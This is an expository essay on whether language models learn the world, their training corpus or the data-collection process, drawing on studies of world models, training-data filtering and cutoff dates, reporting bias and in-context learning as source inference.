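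That answer is convincing for the random-walk model but not for the other two. By the same standard, Beckmann and colleagues could read only 13% of intersections from the shortest-route model and 17% from the one trained on perturbed routes, even though both predict legal turns almost perfectly. Vafa and colleagues had found a similar split in Othello, where a model trained on synthetic games passed their tests and one trained on championship games failed. A network is evidently less likely to learn the whole map when its training text covers only sensible routes or good moves. Web text is also purposeful but far more varied, so it's hard to say which result applies to models trained on it.

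Besides the map, Beckmann and colleagues found that the taxi model has a "goal compass", a representation of the direction to the destination. With both, the model could drive straight there, but it wanders, and often overshoots and loops back, because the rides in its training data did. It represents the world and uses that representation to produce more routes like those in its training data. Until now, this possibility was only a theoretical objection to inferring the world reading from a world model.

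### Tracking the state without the mechanism

A network can predict a process well without representing it in the terms that generated it. *From Kepler to Newton* trained transformers on planetary orbits simulated by computing gravitational forces at every step. Transformers that fitted ellipses to the orbits predicted them better than Newtonian transformers, which calculated forces, because fitting a curve to many points is less sensitive to noise than calculating from two. The ellipse-fitting transformers were better predictors even though their activations matched the forces less closely (R² about 0.9, against 0.999 for the Newtonian ones).

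This is compatible with the theory of belief states. The ellipse and the planet's place on it determine the rest of the orbit, just as position and velocity do. The theory specifies which histories a predictor must distinguish, but not how the predictor represents them.

How we describe what a model represents matters when we ask it for something other than its usual predictions. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, the model's answers about force implied a nonsensical law of gravity, and a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. This problem was not visible in its predictions of position, which were nearly perfect.

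### Worlds that read alike

A predictor needs to distinguish two states of the world only if they lead to different text at some point. Suppose the diarist is an actor on a long film shoot and it never rains. Each shooting day or day off is followed by another of the same kind with probability 0.9. The actor mentions a prop umbrella on 80% of shooting days and 10% of days off. This diary has the same distribution as the first diary. A predictor trained on either would compute a number that rises to 0.89 after one umbrella mention, and nothing in the text would make that number the probability of rain rather than the probability of a shooting day.

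Shai and colleagues point out that infinitely many hidden Markov models can generate the same sequences. They expect a network to learn the belief states of the smallest one. The network would then not represent any detail of the real process that never affects the text, such as the colour of the umbrella if the diarist never writes about it. Hubinger and colleagues give a similar example of a security camera whose footage never shows the wall it is mounted on.

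If the next entry announced a strike that had stopped all filming, the umbrella should disappear from the actor's diary but stay in the other one. As with the two towns' coin reports, the training text doesn't determine which continuation the model gives.

A large collection of text makes this problem much smaller, because it will also contain weather records, reviews of the film and complaints about wet shoes, which a model can combine. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein, Choi and colleagues, 2024) tested this ability by training GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both already chat models, on statements about a city identified only by a code, such as "City 50337". The statements gave only its distance and direction from known cities at least 2,000 km away. A single unnamed point on the globe would explain all of these statements.

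The researchers then asked what the city was. GPT-3.5 gave the correct answer, for example Paris, 56% of the time on average, with no distances in the prompt and no written reasoning. It could also often identify a food typical of the city. In another task, the researchers trained models on documents that each recorded a single coin toss, then tested whether the models could state the coin's bias. Absolute accuracy was low, but models trained on a coin with an 80% chance of heads assigned more probability to the answer "80%" than models trained on a 70% coin did. Distinguishing the two coins with 90% confidence takes at least 122 tosses, so the models must have combined evidence from many documents.

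The ability was unreliable, particularly when the hidden fact had a more complicated structure. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks on which both were tested. The study also trained the models further on special datasets, so it is weaker evidence about pretraining on mixed web text.

GPT-3.5's distance estimates were off by 283 km on average for faraway cities and by more for cities within 2,000 km, probably because its training examples contained no distances that short. Models that could often name the city still had trouble estimating its distance from nearby cities.

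### Why a model of authors isn't enough

The diary illustrates why Hubinger and colleagues ruled out a model of writers alone. Two numbers describe the diarist's habits, 0.8 for wet days and 0.1 for dry ones. A predictor that models those habits perfectly but has no estimate of the weather can't determine which number to use.

Extra detail about the world improves predictions less and less, which is a reason to expect a model to represent things far from the writer more crudely than things nearby. In the diary, knowing that it rained yesterday raises the chance of an umbrella in today's entry from 45% to 73%, while knowing that it rained twenty days ago raises it only to 45.4%.

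Shai and colleagues note that a full belief state for natural language would need more dimensions than a transformer's activations have, so a model must compress it. The Othello models' errors on squares that didn't affect the next move might be an example of such compression, but nobody has measured how the detail in a large language model's representations decreases with distance from the writer.

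A model's inferences from a prompt also depend on how much detail it has about someone's surroundings. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a prompt reporting that Hubinger has left the San Francisco Bay Area. A model with little information might infer that Hubinger had moved home to be near family. A model that also represented that Hubinger grew up in the Bay Area would have to infer another reason, such as an earthquake.

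## What happens between an event and a training token

Suppose a storm brings down a footbridge in a small English town in May 2023. The local newspaper runs a story, a resident posts one line about it on a forum, and someone adds a sentence to the town's Wikipedia page. (Nobody writes about most events.) A model can learn about the collapse only if at least one of these texts gets through the rest of the collection process, and it will also pick up traces of that process.

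Few developers publish the details, but the Allen Institute for AI does for its open models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives the share of documents that each filter removed.

### From web page to training set

About three quarters of Olmo 3's training text comes from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that archives web pages. The newspaper's story might not be in the archive. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) notes that Common Crawl has stopped collecting *New York Times* articles and removed them from its recent releases because of copyright concerns.

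Developers can also apply such decisions retroactively. *Apertus* (2025) describes an open multilingual model whose developers checked which websites blocked AI crawlers at the time and deleted those sites' pages from every crawl since 2013. This cut the multilingual text from 47 trillion tokens to 45 trillion, and the loss was larger in English. If the newspaper starts blocking crawlers in 2025, a training set built this way also excludes its 2023 story.

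A program extracts the text from each archived page's code, and then the filtering starts. Olmo 3's web text began as 252.6 billion documents, crawled between 2013 and the end of 2024.

| Reason for removal | Share removed |
|---|---|
| Address on a list of spam or adult sites | 0.9% of all documents |
| Too short or too long | 40.4% of all documents |
| Too many symbols or too few letters | 22.1% of all documents |
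| Repeats itself | 12.5% of all documents |
| Little left after deleting boilerplate lines | 2.8% of all documents |
| Not in English | 2.4% of all documents |
| Too few sentences, or too many odd ones | 3.7% of all documents |
| Exact copy of another document | 67% of the 38.7 billion left |
| Near copy of another document | 23% of the 12.8 billion left |
| Passage that recurs elsewhere | 14% of the remaining text |
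| Not selected, given its topic and quality score | 67% of the 9.7 billion left |

At most about one crawled document in 80 reaches the training set. An individual page has a better chance, because the archive often holds many crawls of it.

The resident's one line probably fails the length filter. The Wikipedia sentence was written too late for Olmo 3's copy of Wikipedia, which dates from March 2023, although another website may have copied the page after the storm. The newspaper story remains, but it still has to be selected.

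To select documents, Ettinger and colleagues trained a small classifier to score quality. They used mostly chatbot conversations, plus plain-language answers from a question forum, as examples of good text, and ordinary web pages as examples of bad text. Within each of 24 topics, they discarded the lowest-scoring 40% of documents and repeated the highest-scoring ones up to seven times. An explanation of why footbridges fail could therefore appear seven times in the training text, while the report that one fell down could be left out.

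The developers set the weight of each topic by training many small models on different mixtures and estimating which mixture would do best on a set of tests. Science and software gained the most weight. A separate collection of web pages about mathematics made up 0.4% of the available tokens but 2.6% of the tokens used. How often a topic appears in the training distribution therefore depends partly on test scores, not only on how much people write about it. The developers then trained the base model on another 100 billion tokens, more than half of them machine-written.

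This kind of reweighting can change a prediction considerably. In the fair coin example, suppose stories supply 80% of the sentences about the coin and lab records supply 20%. If the developers include seven copies of each lab record and one of each story, the share of heads in the text falls from 70% to 59%, even though the coin and the writers haven't changed.

The last step is to cut the text into tokens, which can split even a year. OLMo 2, for example, receives "2002" as "200" and "2" (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026, *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*).

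### Patterns that come from the collection

Each of these steps leaves patterns in the text, and a predictor lowers its loss by learning them even if they don't correspond to anything in the world. Web pages, for example, contain interface text such as "items in cart" and "read more". Ettinger and colleagues deleted lines containing such phrases, as well as recurring passages of 500 bytes or more, but shorter pieces of interface text can remain if they aren't on a list of phrases to delete.

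The choice of tools also affects the text. *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training* (Mansour and Heckel, 2024) compared seven training sets that different groups had made from Common Crawl. In one, DCLM-Baseline, the extraction program very often put a blank line between sentences. Olmo 3's developers used the same program.

Most of the differences are harder to see. Mansour and Heckel trained a small neural network to identify whether a passage came from C4, RefinedWeb or FineWeb, three datasets made in similar ways. It was right 75% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. On C4 and FineWeb alone it scored 88%, while two machine learning researchers averaged 63% on the same task. No single feature explained its accuracy. Removing the formatting lowered accuracy to 72%, and a simpler classifier that used only word counts still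 scored 63%.

Models reproduce these fingerprints. Mansour and Heckel had three base models, each trained on a different one of the seven datasets, generate text from a single opening token. A classifier trained on the original data identified the right dataset 89% of the time, almost exactly its accuracy on the original text. For models trained on several sources, the same method gave a rough estimate of how much of their training text came from each.

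A model can also lower its loss considerably by learning the patterns of a particular dataset. On DCLM-Baseline text, a small model trained on C4 had a loss 0.53 nats per token higher than one trained on DCLM-Baseline itself, though differences in subject matter account for some of that gap.

These results are hard to reconcile with the world reading, because all seven sets sample the same web and so roughly the same world. They don't help us choose between the corpus and collection readings, which make the same predictions on familiar text.

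### Time as a hidden variable

Web pages often don't include the date they were written, and they almost never include the date a crawler collected them. Hubinger and colleagues therefore treat the collection date as a hidden variable that the model has to estimate from the text, much as a reader of the umbrella diary has to estimate the weather.

Developers usually announce one cutoff date for a model, but parts of its training data can end at different times. Olmo 3's web pages and academic PDFs run to December 2024, its mathematical web pages to September 2024, its scientific preprints to April 2023 and its Wikipedia text to March 2023.

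Even a separate cutoff date for each source can mislead. Cheng and colleagues define a model's effective cutoff for a source as the date of the version the model predicts best. They collected monthly versions of about 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia pages, from 2016 to 2023, and looked for the month with the lowest loss. The RedPajama models' training data included a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, but the models best predicted the versions from mid-2019.

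They found two causes. New crawls contain many old pages, including outdated copies of Wikipedia articles on other websites, and the programs that remove duplicates miss copies with small differences. More than 80% of the Wikipedia documents in RedPajama's data were versions from before 2023. Models trained on the Pile, an older collection, did match the date of their Wikipedia copy, because the Pile's makers had deliberately included that copy three times. In a version of the Pile without the repeats, the effective cutoff moved earlier. A model could therefore learn from the newspaper that the footbridge fell down but still describe it as standing when writing like an encyclopedia.

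A stated cutoff can also be too early. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) notes that a model's knowledge may extend a few months past the stated date, and that the date may cover only the pretraining data. A model's knowledge doesn't stop sharply at the cutoff either. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) tested models trained only on historical text and found that their loss on descriptions of events began to rise shortly before the cutoff. One likely reason is that people keep writing about an event for years, so the training text contains little about the last events before the cutoff.

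Verb tenses give another date. Van Adrichem and colleagues gave 13 base models prompts such as "In 2021 there" and looked for the first year after which "is", "are" and "will" together became more probable than "was" and "were". Their estimates missed the true cutoff by ten months on average, compared with 2.7 years for the Wikipedia method. For the smallest OLMo 2 model, whose data ended in December 2023, tenses gave 2023 and Wikipedia versions gave October 2018. When prompts asked the OLMo 2 base models to write the current year, the average answers fell between 2011 and 2016, and the models gave them a probability of only about 5%. So a model may not treat any single date as the present.

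A language model can fail to match the period of a passage even when the prompt gives strong evidence of its date. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) had GPT-4o continue passages from books published between 1905 and 1914. A classifier trained to date prose placed most of the continuations in the twenty-first century, and twenty examples in the prompt did no better than one. Continuations by a model trained only on text from 1880 to 1914 had nearly the same distribution of estimated dates as the real books. An ideal predictor would infer the period from the passage and keep to it, but GPT-4o is an assistant model, so post-training may explain part of its failure to do so.

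### Asking a model whether future news is real

In 2022, Hubinger and colleagues informally tested whether a model would classify text from after its training data as genuine. They gave text-davinci-002, an early GPT-3.5 model, newspaper excerpts with various dates and asked whether each was authentic. The model often rejected an article dated after 2022 but accepted the same article with an earlier date, even if nothing else in the text indicated the year.

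The model was very inconsistent. It could reject an article dated 2050 but accept it when dated 2100. It also missed obvious clues, accepting a story about success in the midterm elections in years without any, and one about snowy weather in New York in July. The researchers give no counts, and say only that they weakly believe the model treats text about the future as fiction. After investigating future dates, they also dropped an example from their paper in which adding such a date had seemed to help, because they were no longer convinced that the effect was real.

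A consistent result would still have been hard to interpret. If the model had learned a camera that stops in 2022, it should reject an article dated 2050, which the camera could not have recorded. But it should probably also reject the article if it had learned only the distribution of its training text, because nearly all the news dated 2050 in that text would have been fiction.

Nobody seems to have repeated the test on recent models while varying the dates systematically. The closest evidence is mixed:

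- Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *One Fabrication Is Enough*, studied forecasting systems built on recent models, and found that the models called nearly half of genuine news passages fabricated. The news was from 2026 and probably newer than the training data, but the researchers didn't vary the dates, so something else may have caused the mistakes.
- *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) did vary them. Changing every year in 190 documents to 2026 made no difference to frontier models' judgements of whether a person or an AI had written the text. But those judgements are about authorship, and 2026 was the current year when the study appeared.
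- In November 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried to persuade Google's Gemini 3, whose pretraining data ended in 2024, that the year was 2025. As BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued* recounts, it dismissed real news articles as AI-generated fakes. This is a good story, but it is one conversation with an assistant model.

### Learning the process or only its products

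A model that reproduces the distinctive patterns in its training set has learned what the collection process produced. To show that it has learned the process itself, an experimenter would need to change one part of the process and check that the model's output changes in all the ways it should.

Suppose one extraction program puts blank lines between sentences and also drops picture captions. The training data contains news pages extracted with this program, but all its forum pages come from another program that does neither. An experimenter gives the model the start of a forum page with blank lines between sentences. If the model only copies the formatting, it will keep adding blank lines. A model that represents the extraction program separately from the type of page should also leave out the captions, even though its training data contained no forum pages with captions removed.

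Another approach is to look inside the model for information about how it was trained. *Fresh in memory* (2025) reports that after a model was fine-tuned on facts in six stages, its average activations for those stages lay along a straight line, in the order of training. Models could access this information directly, though it need not appear in any document. But it concerns the order of training, not how anyone collected the text. It might also be a side effect of newer facts leaving fresher traces, which the model doesn't need for predicting text.

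A better test would be to find the model's internal estimate of the collection date and edit it, as Beckmann and colleagues did with the taxi's position in Manhattan. If the model has only one estimate, a single edit should change both the verb tenses and the stated year.

Van Adrichem and colleagues tried something close to this and found that the tense date and the stated year could each change with little effect on the other. Edits to the weights that brought the tense date within six years of a target left the stated year almost unchanged. Giving the year in a system prompt (standing instructions for an assistant model) changed the stated year in 94.6% of cases and the tense date in only 1.7%. The researchers also got a similar tense date for OLMo 2 just by counting how often years and tenses occur together in its training data.

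This looks more like a set of separate habits than a unified estimate of when the text was collected. But most of the models were small, and they learned to state the correct year only in post-training, so a large base model could still have a more unified estimate.

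## What gets written down and what does not

The biggest selection of training text happens before a crawler collects anything, because most events are never written about and people don't choose their subjects at random. Reporting bias is the gap between how often things happen and how often people write about them. *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (Gordon and Van Durme, 2013) described the problem for programs that collected general facts by counting how often text stated them.

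They trace it partly to a conversational norm described by the philosopher Paul Grice, that speakers should tell people as much as they need to know and no more. Readers assume that a man has two legs, so writers mention how many he has only when he has one. Writers also prefer to report what interests people, so reports of a forest fire count the houses it destroyed but rarely the chipmunks it killed.

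### From odds in the world to odds in text

Call the average number of mentions per event its reporting rate. The number of mentions of a kind of event is then the number of events times their reporting rate. Dividing one kind by another gives

odds in text = odds in the world × ratio of reporting rates

For the fair coin, the formula gives odds of 7 to 3, the same 70% heads as before.

Suppose motorcycle crashes are 1,000 times as common as plane crashes, but each plane crash gets 5,000 times as many mentions as each motorcycle crash. Plane crashes will then appear in text 5 times as often as motorcycle crashes (5,000 ÷ 1,000), and a model that matches the text will reproduce that ratio.

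Gordon and Van Durme compared the number of crashes in the United States in 2006 with how often phrases such as "plane crash" appeared in about a trillion words of web text from around that year.

| Vehicle | Crashes | Mentions | Mentions per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 4,341,688 | 1,748,832 | 0.4 |
| Motorcycle | 101,474 | 269,158 | 2.7 |
| Plane | 83 | 603,933 | 7,276 |

Motorcycle crashes were about 1,200 times as common as plane crashes but got fewer than half as many mentions, so a plane crash got roughly 2,700 times as many mentions on average as a motorcycle crash. This estimate is crude because the web also discusses crashes from other years and countries.

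The same text contains "murdered" four times as often as "breathed", and "was late" 15 times as often as "was on time". It mentions people's heads over a thousand times as often as their gallbladders. Cyc, a database of common-sense knowledge, once inferred that everyone born before 1900 was famous, because it only contained famous people from that period.

### The colour of a banana

Counts like these don't show what a language model learns from the text. Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021) tested this in *The World of an Octopus*, using the colours of 521 common objects. They paid people to rate how often each object comes in each of 11 colours, then counted how often those colours appeared next to the object's name in Google Books.

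"Green banana" was more than four times as common as "yellow banana". Writers gave a colour in 5.6% of mentions of objects with one typical colour, such as carrots, and in 20.3% of mentions of objects that come in any colour, such as cars. This fits Grice's norm, since readers already know a carrot's colour.

For objects with one typical colour, the colour most often mentioned with the object in Google Books was correct 43.9% of the time. Language models completing sentences such as "Most bananas are" did no better. The best version of GPT-2 scored 40.4%, and the best version of RoBERTa, a model that fills in blanks, scored 42.9%.

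*Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues, 2022) repeated the test on much larger models, with the prompt "It is known that most bananas have the color". The results below are for GPT-3, with five solved examples in the prompt and all 521 objects. The model sizes are estimates. Choosing the most common colour in Google Books would score 36.3%.

| Parameters | Correct colour | Correlation with people's ratings | Correlation with text counts |
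|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 20.5% | 0.25 | 0.42 |
| 1.3 billion | 28.8% | 0.37 | 0.52 |
| 6.7 billion | 42.4% | 0.47 | 0.57 |
| 175 billion | 63.1% | 0.62 | 0.56 |

As the models grew, they at first matched both the text counts and people's ratings more closely. The largest model matched the ratings better still, but the counts slightly less well. It was right 82.3% of the time on objects with one typical colour. PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, did about as well.

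Liu and colleagues conclude that very large models can overcome some reporting bias. The models do overcome the bias in counts of neighbouring words, but this is weaker evidence than it seems that they predict the world. Someone who writes "It is known that most bananas have the color" will almost certainly go on to write "yellow", so a model could get the right answer just by predicting text well. The small models' "green" was a mistake even as a prediction of text. Liu and colleagues similarly note that large models may have learned how writers use words like "most". The test doesn't measure which colour the model would choose in a story about somebody's lunch.

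### Unlikely events and impossible ones

Reporting bias should distort a language model's predictions more for unusual events than for impossible ones, because people write about unusual events out of proportion to how often they happen but hardly ever write about impossible ones.

*Event knowledge in large language models* (Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues, 2022) compared the probabilities that five models gave to pairs of sentences. In one set of 128 pairs, swapping two nouns usually made the event impossible, as in "The laptop bought the teacher". The models gave the sensible sentence the higher probability in 93–98% of these pairs. In another set of 129 pairs, the swap only made the event unlikely, as in "The boy tutored the nanny", and the models' scores fell to 74–84%. People scored 100% on the first set and 95% on the second.

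Kauf and colleagues suggest reporting bias as one explanation for the gap. Another is that a verb such as "bought" needs a living subject, which a model can learn as a fact about language without learning much about shopping. The pairs with unlikely events were also less clear-cut to people, whose plausibility ratings for them were closer together.

Later work suggests that even the high scores are less reliable than they look. In *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025) tested base models, including versions of Llama 3 and Gemma 2, on pairs of sentences in which the possible event was also strange. In one pair, a car gets a parking ticket from "the explorer" or from "the brake". An explorer could conceivably write a ticket, but "brake" is more closely related to cars. Every model performed at or below chance on pairs like this. In a separate family of models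 of 14 million to 12 billion parameters, no model scored above chance at any point in training.

Reporting bias doesn't explain this result, because people don't over-report brakes that issue parking tickets. The models seem to favour words that suit the topic, which helps them predict nearly any normal text. Sentences where this preference leads to a wrong prediction are so rare that they barely raise the training loss, as with the notice about the swapped coin.

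### Pictures and their captions

Adding images should help, since a photograph shows a yellow banana whether or not anyone mentions the colour. Paik and colleagues found that training on pictures with text reduced the bias about colour but didn't eliminate it.

But image captions leave things out too. In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) searched LAION, a collection of about two billion captioned web images, for four kinds of language that people tend to omit. They estimate that only 0.1% of captions describe where things are in relation to each other, 0.1% mention something absent, 0.2% describe what comes before or after, and 1.7% give a count. By comparison, 3.2% contain the word "black".

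They then tested models that learn to match pictures with captions. On questions about what an object is not, where guessing would score 25%, the models scored 12–16%. Across 32 models, more training data and computation helped with counting, barely helped with negation, and didn't help with position or time. Adding translated captions from other languages didn't help either.

Kamath and colleagues have a plausible explanation for why this seems to contradict the results on colour. Black shoes and a black horse are visibly the same colour, so a model can learn "black" from one and apply it to the other. "Before a game" and "before an exam" have much less in common visually. A larger model can make better use of scattered evidence, but it can't recover something that the data almost never contain.

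These models match captions instead of predicting tokens, so the experiment is better evidence about the data than about the readings. Some models that generate text did much better, and several commercial ones scored above 90% on position. Their developers haven't published the training data, so the improvement could come from scale or from better captions.

People can supply the information they usually leave out, and they do so more often when asked. When Kamath and colleagues had people caption 100 images using an older dataset's instructions, two captions contained a negation and two mentioned time. With instructions that asked for both, the numbers rose to 52 and 44.

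### Who writes, what they publish and what they get wrong

Three other effects also separate text from the world, and each needs a different correction.

Writers aren't a random sample of the people to whom things happen, and different groups of writers report things at different rates, so changing the mix of writers changes the text even if the world stays the same. In Paik and colleagues' counts, the colour mentioned most often for a single-colour object was right 43.9% of the time in Google Books but only 25.3% in Wikipedia. Some of that gap may come from the subjects Wikipedia covers and its smaller size, so it isn't a clean measure of the effect of authorship.

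Publication bias is the tendency to publish positive findings more readily than negative ones. Suppose 100 laboratories test a useless drug and five find an effect by chance. If journals publish 90% of the positive results and 10% of the negative ones, then on average 4.5 positive and 9.5 negative papers appear. About a third of the published papers report an effect that doesn't exist, though each may describe its experiment accurately.

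Ordinary writing also mentions success more often than failure. Gordon and Van Durme found "won the race" 66,011 times and "lost the race" 10,430 times, although most races have at least as many losers as winners.

The formula for reporting bias can't produce repeated falsehoods. If something never happens, its odds in the world are zero, and they remain zero whatever the reporting rate, so false reports have to be added separately. Gordon and Van Durme describe a program that extracted 327 instances of the claim that the Earth may revolve around the Sun, and 126 of the reverse. Some of the 126 could come from fantasy, or from the program misreading sentences that deny the claim. A predictor needs to reproduce such claims where writers make them, unless developers mark them as claims in the training data.

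### Working back to the world

A defender of the world reading can reply that none of this matters to a strong enough predictor, because reporting habits are regular and it could learn and correct for them. *What is Newsworthy?* (Armona, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2024) supports the premise that these habits are regular. It found that a simple statistical rule predicts many features of what US television news reports.

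The formula has one known quantity and two unknown ones. Text that mentions plane crashes five times as often as motorcycle crashes fits equally well with a world where motorcycle crashes are 1,000 times as common but writers strongly prefer to write about planes, and one where plane crashes are five times as common and writers have no preference. The two towns' coin reports had the same problem, and more text of the same kind wouldn't solve it.

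A different kind of text can separate how often events happen from how often they are reported. The simplest example is a complete record, such as an accident register, which gives the true odds directly. The predictor can compare the register with the news to work out the reporting rates, which may also apply to similar events that have no register.

Two incomplete sources can also be enough to estimate a total. Say a newspaper reports 30 motorcycle crashes in a year, a doctor's blog describes 40, and 12 crashes appear in both. The newspaper covered 12 of the doctor's 40, or 30%. If the two sources select crashes independently, the newspaper covered about 30% of all crashes, so its 30 reports imply a total of about 100. But if both are more likely to cover bloody crashes, they will overlap more. With 20 crashes in common, the same calculation gives only 60, and the shared preference can't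 be detected from the overlap alone.

A predictor could also rely on a known rule for what people say. In *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, Merrill and colleagues (2022) proved that if writers follow an idealised version of Grice's norms, one can tell from a perfect model's probabilities which sentences imply which others. This works because such writers avoid adding what they have already implied. Real people repeat themselves to avoid being misunderstood, and the paper leaves that case for later work.

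Writers also imply things they would never bother to state. Gordon and Van Durme give the examples "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break", which suggests that a dropped glass usually breaks, and "Both my legs hurt", which suggests that people have two legs. These clues are useful for learning what is normal, but they don't give its frequency.

People's own estimates of risk are a less reliable guide. The essay site Read the Sequences describes a 1979 study by Combs and Slovic, who found that people's mistaken beliefs about causes of death correlated strongly (0.85 and 0.89) with how often two newspapers reported those causes. A model that learned about risk from what people say about it would pick up much of the same bias.

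So the reply is right about only some subjects. It works best where somebody has kept a full count, or where several sources leave out different things. If every writer leaves out the same thing and it affects nothing else they write, no predictor, however strong, can recover it from text.

### Asking for the number

Even if a model has inferred the true frequency, using it in ordinary completions would raise its loss. In the invented crash example, suppose a news story leaves open only whether the crash involved a plane or a motorcycle. A model that used the true odds of 1,000 to 1 would have a loss about 5.3 nats higher on that word than one that matched the text, compared with a penalty of 0.08 nats for getting the coin sentences wrong. Training should therefore lead the model to use the true frequency only where writers would give it, such as in a table of accident statistics.

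Plečko, Okanović and colleagues (2025), in *Epidemiology of Large Language Models*, compared two ways of getting real-world frequencies out of a model, using ten sources of US data on subjects such as health, work and crime. In one format, they asked, for example, whether a person aged 16 had ever used marijuana, and took the model's probabilities for "yes" and "no". In the other, they asked the model to state the probability that a person of that age had used it. A score of 0 meant no better than a simple baseline such as even odds, and 100 meant statistically indistinguishable from the data. On the simpler questions, the best average scores were 22 for the first format and 41 for the second.

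Asking for the number helped, but part of the difference may come from the yes-or-no format. Under Wagner and Abend's distinction, a model giving its best answer should put all its probability on the likelier option, so a low score on yes-or-no questions doesn't prove that it lacks the information.

The score of 41 is poor in itself. On a harder set of questions, answering with the population average every time scored 46, and if that had been the zero point, every model would have scored near zero. The strongest models tested were GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, which are well behind current ones. For three of the four datasets on which models did best, the relevant tables are on public websites. This suggests the models may have read the figures rather than inferred them from biased reports, although Plečko and colleagues found no sign that memorisation explained the scores.

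The gap between stating a distribution and producing it is larger for opinion surveys. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o 100 survey questions. When the model estimated the spread of public opinion in a single answer, its estimates differed from the real survey by 0.22 on average, on a scale where 0 is a perfect match and 1 is no overlap. When it answered as 100 different people, the average difference was 0.46. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (2024) had called this the knowledge-to-simulation gap.

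GPT-4o is an assistant, so its tendency to give the true frequencies only when asked for them may not be typical of language models in general. Jang and colleagues found that post-training causes much of the problem. They gave models a distribution in the prompt and asked for samples from it. Three base models missed the target by about 0.2 on average, and their assistant versions by 0.34 to 0.54. In the OLMo 2 family, the error grew with every stage of post-training.

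How accurately a model captures people's behaviour also depends on what it has learned to produce. *BehaviorBench* (2026) found that most general-purpose models describe behaviour more accurately than they simulate it. Models built specifically to imitate behaviour tend to be better at simulating it, and one of them, Centaur-70B, ranked second at simulating and last at describing.

A cleaner test would use a single base model and two prompts about the same events, one that opens like a news story and one that opens like a statistical table. If the model has learned both how often such events happen and how often they are reported, it should give more probability to plane crashes after the first prompt and to motorcycle crashes after the second. The test would need a frequency that no training document states, so that the model couldn't simply reproduce a memorised table.

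## How a predictor infers who wrote the prompt

News stories and accident tables mention the same crashes at different frequencies, so a predictor that sees only a document's opening lines will predict the rest better if it can infer which kind of document it is. Inferring the author, website and date helps in the same way. We call this unobserved origin the document's latent source.

### The mixture formula

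Suppose every training document comes from one of several latent sources, s. The probability of the next token is then

p(next | prompt) = Σ_s p(s | prompt) × p(next | s, prompt)

The formula averages the sources' predictions, weighting each by the probability of its source given the prompt, as in the earlier example of stories and lab records.

Suppose engineers write 10% of the posts on a forum about bridges and hobbyists write the rest. Each token of a new post is 1.5 times as probable from an engineer as from a hobbyist, so the odds that the author is an engineer start at 1 to 9 and grow by 50% with every token. Suppose also that the probability that the next word is "deflection" is 0.2 if the author is an engineer and 0.02 if the author is a hobbyist.

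| Tokens read | Probability of an engineer | Probability that "deflection" comes next |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.04 |
| 5 | 45.8% | 0.10 |
| 6 | 55.9% | 0.12 |
| 10 | 86.5% | 0.18 |
| 20 | 99.7% | 0.20 |

The engineer becomes the more likely author at the sixth token. A low prior only delays this. If engineers wrote one post in a million, it would happen at the 35th token. In real text, some tokens favour one author and some the other, but if an engineer is writing, the log odds in favour of the engineer rise on average by the KL divergence between the two authors' predictions per token.

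The formula holds for any way of sorting the training documents into groups. A perfect predictor would satisfy it for engineers and hobbyists, and also for left-handed and right-handed writers, even if nothing in the network represented handedness. So the formula alone doesn't show that a network estimates who is writing. It also covers only sources that contributed to the training text, which fits the corpus reading. The matching-stream reading also includes sources that contributed no training text.

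### Picking up a task from examples

In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt, without any change to its parameters. Xie, Liang and colleagues argue in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021) that this is the same inference about sources. When they give GPT-3 the lines "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", followed by "Marie Curie was", its most probable next word is "Polish". Short biographies tend to go from a name to a nationality to an occupation, so a model that has learned to recognise them can also recognise the pattern in the prompt.

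Their theory makes strong assumptions. It assumes that each document has a single latent "concept", which sets the transition probabilities of the hidden Markov model that generates the whole document. It also assumes that the trained network matches the resulting distribution exactly, and that the concept behind the prompt is among those behind the training documents.

Even then, the prompt is an odd document, because no biography jumps from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". Each join between examples can count as evidence against the right concept. Xie and colleagues proved that if each example provides more evidence for the right concept than the joins can provide against it, the model's top answer becomes the best possible one as the number of examples grows. In the forum example, suppose each join favoured the hobbyist by a factor of 10. Examples of five tokens favour the engineer by a factor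 of only 7.6, so adding more of them would shift the evidence towards the hobbyist. With six tokens the factor is 11.4, so each added example would shift it towards the engineer.

They tested this on an artificial language with five concepts. Transformers and recurrent networks both learned from examples in the prompt, and did better with more and longer examples. Learning from the prompt failed when the training text had only one concept or when the prompt followed a concept absent from training.

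One of their results supports the argument that the loss doesn't determine what a model does with unusual prompts. A 12-layer transformer with a loss of 1.33 on new documents answered 81% of prompts correctly, while a recurrent network with a slightly worse loss of 1.35 answered 96% correctly.

*Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* (Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion with much weaker assumptions. When the training loss is at its minimum, the average loss at each position equals the entropy of that token given the tokens before it. If the statistics of the text don't depend on position, extra context can't increase this entropy, so a well-trained network of any kind must, on average, predict later tokens at least as well as earlier ones.

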